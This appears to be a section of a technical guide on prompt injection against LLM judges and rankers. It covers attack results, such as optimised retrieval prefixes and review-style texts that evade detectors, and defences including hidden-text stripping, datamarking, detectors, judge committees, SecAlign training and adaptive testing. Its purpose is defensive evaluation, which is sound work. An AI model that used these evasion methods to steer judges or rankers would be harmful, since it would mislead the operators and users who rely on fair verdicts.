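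With one planted document instead of five, the strongest version of the attack still succeeded on 58.6% of the Google queries and 31.6% of a set of Bing queries. Keyword retrieval reduced the five-document attack's success rate on the Google queries from 72.2% to 48.6%. The attack also succeeded less often when the model writing the answers was larger, with a rate of 67.2% for Qwen2.5-14B compared with 83.4% for the 7B version.

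Attackers have an advantage in question answering that they lack in shopping. A new page can state a false answer more directly than many honest pages state the true one, while a seller's listing competes with others that may suit the query just as well. The 72% and the product study's 59% therefore measure different things. But both studies found that fluent text on the right subject gets past a ranker much more easily than a plain command does.

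Optimising an attack for the ranker doesn't always make it much more successful. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), adding the ranker's score to the attack's objective raised success from 46.8% to 51.2% and increased the time per document from 15 to 42 minutes.

### Getting a command past the retriever

In the product study, BM25 retrieval dropped half of the listings that contained commands, but an attacker can also design text to get through retrieval. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues split the planted text into the command and a short prefix that serves only to get the text retrieved. Their program samples thousands of random prefixes, keeps those that bring the text's vector closest to the query's, and makes their tokens more likely in the next round, repeating this process over many rounds. It needs the embedding model's outputs but not its weights, and costs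 as little as $0.21 per query.

The tests used 100 queries on each of 11 collections. Without a prefix, the command never appeared in the top five results. With a prefix of five to ten tokens, it appeared there for nearly every query on seven of the collections. On harder collections such as MS MARCO, where many legitimate documents closely match each query, a prefix of about 15 tokens typically put the command in the top five for more than 80% of queries.

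Without a prefix, the command failed completely when Chang and colleagues planted it as a separate document, but half of the attacked listings in the product study survived BM25. The results differ because the product study attached the command to a listing that already matched the query. The owner of the soup recipe is in a similar position, starting with a page about lentils.

The attacker has to prepare the prefix for a particular query, and a prefix prepared on the wrong embedding model often fails. In these retrieval tests, the five results were the final selection, so no separate ranker assessed the odd string of tokens. A ranker like MiniLM might well reject the page, while a chat model might ignore the prefix and follow the command. None of these studies combined the prefix with a command, so the 12% success rate for criterion replacement applies to one unrevised text and is not an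 upper limit for commands in general.

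## Hardening a judge and testing it again

An operator whose judge has failed a test can start with cheap defences, such as cleaning the input and rewriting the prompt, before paying for more models, retraining or human reviewers. There is little evidence on how well these defences work for judges. Al Masoud and colleagues sort the research into five classes, and the only class on defence covers judges that detect threats to other systems. Some of the figures below therefore come from related tasks.

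### Stripping hidden text

Software that reads a PDF can compare each character's colour with its background, check its size and position, and drop any text a person couldn't see. A slower method is to turn each page into an image and run character recognition on it, so that the judge receives roughly the text a human reader would see. For web pages, the converter can discard metadata, image descriptions and link labels.

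Filtering out invisible text stops hidden commands from reaching the judge. The main drawback is that the filter can also remove legitimate text. Scanned documents often store their recognised words in an invisible layer behind the image, so the filter would delete all their text. Some of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found in CVs was also innocent, which is a reason to remove such text without automatically rejecting the applicant.

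The same stage can decode disguised requests. Maloyan describes a 2024 competition in which entrants tried to extract a secret from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. System instructions, a filtering program and a second model acting as a filter together cut the success rate from about 90% to between 15% and 25%. Four kinds of attack still got through. Three disguised the request by writing it as computer code, giving characters as numbers, or splitting words into pieces. Maloyan recommends converting all of these to plain text before any filtering. Such conversion does not help against the fourth kind, which presented the request as legitimate debugging.

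Stripping also does nothing about visible text. A shop that puts an invented award in its product description has hidden nothing.

### Marking off untrusted text

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, lists three ways to show a model which text came from outside. Delimiting puts labels around the text. Datamarking changes the text throughout to mark every word as external, for instance by replacing each space with an unusual symbol. Encoding converts the text into a form such as Base64, and the operator explains in the prompt that the decoded text is material to evaluate.

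Attackers can forge fixed labels, as in the constant answer that topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard. A label is much harder to forge if the software generates a new one for each call. Eight random letters and digits allow $36^8$ combinations, or about 2.8 trillion, and the attacker has to write the page before the software picks one. But given what Ye and colleagues found about style, a passage that sounds like the operator may still work even if the label is intact. Datamarking might help more, because it changes how the text itself looks.

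Delimiters add a few tokens. Datamarking adds more, and it makes spelling and style harder to grade because it inserts symbols throughout every essay. Encoding needs a judge that can decode reliably, and a weaker one may misread documents that contain no attack.

Some systems also have more than one kind of legitimate author. *Can AI Judge You?* gives the example of an instruction to waive a mandatory qualification and shortlist a candidate, which is an attack if an ordinary evaluator writes it and a valid exception if an authenticated administrator does. Because the words are identical, the software has to check who sent them and either tell the judge or apply the exception outside the model.

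### Tightening the grading prompt

The operator can tell the judge in its prompt that passages are material to evaluate, that no passage may change the criteria, and that an unsupported claim earns no credit. This takes almost no effort, but the effect varies widely. A stricter prompt nearly removed one weakness in GPT-4o-mini, while a defensive instruction in *LongPIBench* more than doubled the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B approved untouched code changes.

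After changing a judge's prompt, an operator needs to run it again on clean inputs and test it on attacks that the prompt's author hasn't seen. An operator who rewrites a prompt until it resists ten particular texts has learned little about whether it will resist others. A simple precaution is to divide the attacks by family before starting, revise the prompt using some families, and keep the others for the final test.

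### Detecting injections

A detector is a separate model that reads each document before the judge does and decides whether it contains an attack. *Can It Reach the Generator?* tested four detectors on the seven product-listing attacks. Two, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, are safety graders. The third, Prompt Guard 2, is a small model (86 million parameters) that Meta built to recognise injections and jailbreaks. The fourth is a version of Prompt Guard 2 that the researchers trained further on attacked and clean listings from 104 shopping queries.

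They scored the detectors by F1, which combines two shares. Precision $P$ is the share of flagged documents that really contain an attack, and recall $R$ is the share of attacked documents that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose 120 documents contain an attack and a detector flags 100 documents, 90 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.90, its recall is 0.75, and its F1 is 0.82. The table gives F1 as a percentage for tests in which half of the listings contained an attack.

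| Attack | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard | Prompt Guard 2 | Prompt Guard 2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion replacement | 21.0 | 1.5 | 95.6 | 98.6 |
| Review style | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 98.1 |
| Argument style | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 |
| Tree search | 19.7 | 42.3 | 0.0 | 95.4 |
| StealthRank | 25.7 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 98.4 |
| RAF | 21.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 90.4 |
| STS | 73.8 | 1.5 | 80.6 | 98.6 |

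The review-style and argument-style texts, which did best in the full search pipeline, got past every off-the-shelf detector. This is unsurprising for the two safety graders, since an enthusiastic product review isn't harmful content. Prompt Guard 2 worked as its makers intended. It caught about nine in ten criterion replacements, which are commands, with no false alarms, but missed nearly all the review-style and argument-style texts.

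The fine-tuned detector averaged 96.9%. (The paper's introduction gives 97.3%, which doesn't match its table.) It still missed about 15% of the RAF texts, based on its precision and F1. More importantly, the training data included all seven attack methods, so only the test queries were new to the detector. The researchers attribute the good result to a simple, consistent pattern that the attacks share. The argument-style texts, for instance, were all based on one worked example. Someone who starts from a different example might produce a different pattern, and the experiment doesn't show whether the detector would recognise it.

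#### When attacks are rare

A detector's false alarms matter more as attacks become rarer. Suppose a detector catches every attacked document and wrongly flags 2.8% of clean ones, about as the fine-tuned detector did on criterion replacement. Here is what would happen with 10,000 documents.

| Share attacked | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 5,000 | 140 | 2.7% |
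| One in ten | 1,000 | 252 | 20% |
| One in a hundred | 100 | 277 | 73% |
| One in a thousand | 10 | 280 | 97% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Only the number of clean documents it has to read has changed. If $p$ is the share of documents that contain an attack, and FPR is the share of clean documents that the detector wrongly flags, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are false} = \frac{\text{FPR}\,(1-p)}{\text{FPR}\,(1-p) + R\,p}.$$

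The low rates in the table seem realistic, since Zhang and colleagues rarely found planted instructions in CVs. If one document in a thousand contains an attack, at least half of the alarms will be correct only if the detector wrongly flags no more than about one clean document in a thousand. A test on 3,000 clean documents with no false alarms would barely support a claim that the false-alarm rate is that low.

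*Can It Reach the Generator?* also ran the detectors on the ten listings from each search, of which about one in ten had been attacked. The fine-tuned detector's average F1 fell to 81.2%, and about 29% of its alarms were false. The paper attributes this to the imbalance between clean and attacked listings, and says that the detector was not flagging too many clean ones. But the imbalance alone should have made only about 20% of the alarms false. Calculating recall from precision and F1, as $R = F_1P/(2P-F_1)$, shows that the detector still caught about 95% of attacked listings, compared with 97% before. The share of clean listings that it wrongly flagged must therefore have risen, from about 2.8% to about 4.4% if exactly one in ten listings had been attacked.

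One likely reason is that the clean listings in training and in the balanced test were the original versions of listings that the researchers then attacked, whereas those in the second test were whatever else the search returned. Attacked listings may also have made up less than a tenth of the second test. If a search stayed in the test after losing its attacked listing at retrieval, it would have added ten clean listings and no attacked one. False alarms were most common for criterion replacement (33.8%), whose listings dropped out at retrieval most often, and least common for the argument style (25.2%), whose listings rarely did.

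A 4.4% false-alarm rate is high for the operator. In a search with ten honest listings, the detector would flag at least one of them about 36% of the time if its errors were independent. Removing every flagged listing would hurt many honest shops. It would also let a dishonest shop get a rival's page removed by writing an injection into a customer review there. Prompt Guard 2 without the extra training is safer for automatic removal because it raised no false alarms here. The operator could then send listings flagged by the fine-tuned version to a slower check.

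### Polling several judges

In a committee, several models judge the same case and the majority verdict is used. Maloyan measured how well this resists the adaptive search from the five-judge study and compared it with three filters. Each rate has a margin of error of five to seven percentage points.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None (Gemma-3-4B) | 73.8% |
| Content moderation | 67.5% |
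| Filter for instructions | 63.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 58.4% |
| All the filters together | 42.1% |
| Committee of three models | 39.4% |
| Committee of five models | 26.8% |
| Committee of seven models | 19.3% |

Each filter did little on its own. Maloyan estimates that the samples were large enough to reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more, and only the perplexity filter's gain is that large, assuming the filters protected the same judge. Together, the filters did about as well as one would expect if each caught different texts. Multiplying the three separate reductions gives a rate of 46%, and the measured rate was 42%.

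The committees resisted the attack better than Gemma-3-4B, which was the most vulnerable of the five judges in the study. The same attack succeeded 42.9% of the time against Claude 3 Opus, the best single judge, and 39.4% against a committee of three, a difference too small to clearly favor the committee. The committee of seven does clearly better than any of the five judges.

A classical result, the Condorcet jury theorem, explains when voting helps. If an attack fools each of $k$ judges with probability $p$, independently of the others, and $k$ is odd, it fools the majority with probability

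$$\sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{j}p^j(1-p)^{k-j}.$$

With $p = 0.3$, this is 22% for three judges and 13% for seven. With $p = 0.738$, the rate for Gemma-3-4B, it is 83% for three judges, which is worse than using one. Maloyan acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover the open models for this reason, and suggests instead that a text tailored to one model transfers only partly to the others. The figures fit that explanation, because seven independent judges would end up at 19.3% if the attack fooled each of them about 35% of the time, which is less than adaptive search achieved against any judge it had been tailored to.

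By that explanation, the protection could fail if an attacker can query the whole committee, or copies of its members, and search for text that works on most of them at once. It could also fail if the members share weaknesses, as the safety graders in the coin-flip study did. In Maloyan's preliminary experiments, committees from a single model family reduced attack success much less than mixed ones.

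An operator who can see the models' probabilities can average them instead of counting votes. Maloyan proves that such a committee is no more sensitive to small input changes than its members are on average. It can still be more sensitive than its most robust member, and the proof doesn't cover majority voting.

A committee of seven models needs about seven times the computation of one. Maloyan rates the committee as a good trade-off, using a score that divides the gain in robustness by the sum of the loss of usefulness and the extra waiting time, which is short when the models run in parallel. An operator who pays for every call and includes that cost would get a less favourable score.

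### Training the judge to ignore instructions in data

The defences so far leave the judge unchanged. An operator who can retrain the judge may be able to make it less likely to follow a planted instruction.

StruQ, short for structured queries, is a method from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. A front end puts the operator's instructions and the outside text in separate fields, divided by reserved tokens, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the outside text. The researchers also fine-tune the model on examples in which the outside text sometimes contains a planted instruction, and the correct output always follows the operator's instructions and not the planted one.

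SecAlign, a later method, shows the model a bad output as well as a good one. For a ranker, the input $x$ might be the lentil query with a command planted in the soup recipe, the good output $y_w$ the letter of the food-safety page, and the bad output $y_l$ the letter of the recipe. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

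where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly to push. The loss falls as the good output becomes more probable than it was at the start and the bad one less probable. The instruction hierarchy of Wallace and colleagues pursues the same goal with more levels of authority.

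If the attacked passage is always the worse one in a judge's training examples, the judge can learn that any passage containing an instruction should lose. It would then reject good pages about prompt injection, or a recipe with a command in a reader's comment. The training set also needs examples where the attacked passage is the better choice, along with ordinary comparisons without attacks to preserve the judge's accuracy.

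How well such training works depends heavily on the test. MetaSecAlign 8B, a model trained this way, resisted injections in short inputs but not in the long documents of *LongPIBench*. Maloyan's review of the wider literature likewise reports that training against attacks mainly protects against the kinds included in training, can lower accuracy on clean inputs, and sometimes makes a model more vulnerable to other kinds. None of these methods teaches a judge to doubt a false claim, since a claim isn't an instruction.

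Retraining requires access to the model's weights and a lot of compute. For ranking, a less demanding option is to use a model that doesn't readily follow commands, such as Flan-T5, though pasting queries into a page may still raise its rank.

### What developers report about their own models

Operators who rent a closed model depend on how its developer trained it. Developers publish safety test results in documents called system cards, and recent ones cover prompt injection. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks that OpenAI's automated attacker wrote. Attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

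OpenAI's October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also has a section on prompt injection. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. OpenAI describes the larger GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

A judge mostly faces indirect attacks, so 97.13% is the more relevant score. If that score means 2.87% of attacks succeeded, an attacker with 20 independent tries would succeed at least once about 44% of the time.

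These scores are a reason to prefer a newer model, but they can't replace a test of the judge. An agent benchmark typically checks whether the model carried out a planted action, such as sending data, while a judge can fail by giving a score of seven instead of five. In *LongPIBench*, claims of authority worked on GPT-5.6 more than half the time, even though OpenAI measured a very low failure rate for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol.

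### Sending doubtful cases to people

The votes a committee already casts also provide a measure of doubt. In Maloyan's design, the software calculates the share of members that agree with the majority and flags the case for a person if that share is too low. An attack that changes the votes of four judges out of seven would get the verdict it wants, but a reviewer would see the case because agreement is only 57%.

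The agreement threshold determines how many cases go to reviewers. Suppose that each of seven judges errs independently on 10% of ordinary cases. If the operator requires six to agree, about 15% of those cases go to reviewers. If it requires five, under 3% do. Real judges tend to disagree on the same close calls, so the operator should measure the actual rate in a run without attacks before hiring reviewers.

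Maloyan doesn't measure how much this review improves the verdicts. The review can miss an attack that fools all seven judges, because it looks like an easy case. The operator can partly address this by having people also check a random sample of confident verdicts. If 1% of accepted documents contain an attack, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

Reviewers need to see both the original page and the extracted text, because a hidden command appears only in the text and a strange layout only on the page. It also helps if they decide before they see the judge's verdict and explanation, which might sway them. Reviewers can still miss attacks, because praise that raises a judge's mark may raise theirs as well, and someone with hundreds of alarms to review doesn't have time to check whether a shop really won an award.

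### Testing with attacks revised for the defence

Rerunning the old attacks after adding a defence is a useful check for mistakes, but it measures only how the system handles attackers who haven't noticed the change, because those attacks were written before the defence existed. Later attackers can start with whichever attacks still work.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) puts the problem in its title, and its subtitle adds that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. The order of moves matters because a defence is fixed once the operator has installed it, while the attacker can study it for as long as it runs. In the search methods described earlier, the attacker only has to change the quantity that the program minimises. Against a detector, it can become

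$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{detector}},$$

where the first term is small when the judge gives the desired verdict, the second is small when the detector sees nothing wrong, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Against a committee, the program can average the verdict loss over all the members. An attacker without weights can let a second model propose new wordings and tell it which ones the detector caught.

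The tester should do the same, in roughly this order.

1. Run the clean cases through the defended system, and count changed verdicts, rejected honest documents and added delay.
2. Replay the old attacks to find faults in the installation.
3. Write or search for new attacks with full knowledge of the defence, apart from secrets that change with every call, such as a random label.
4. Let the search see the outcome of the whole system, including filters, votes and error handling.
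5. Give the search as many tries as it had against the undefended judge, and report both success rates.

For example, suppose the attack that succeeded 28% of the time in the earlier invented test succeeds only 4% of the time when the tester replays it against a new detector, but a search aimed at the detector raises the rate to 21%. Against an attacker who knows about it, the detector lowers the success rate by seven points, not the 24 measured in the replay. That reduction may still justify using the detector if it takes little compute.

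Such tests use a lot of model calls. Maloyan's adaptive search keeps 50 candidate texts for 20 rounds, or 1,000 calls per case. Testing 200 cases takes 200,000 calls, or 1.4 million against a committee of seven. A tester with less money can attack fewer cases, but then finding no successful attack is weaker evidence that the judge is robust. The result also applies only to the kind of search the tester tried.
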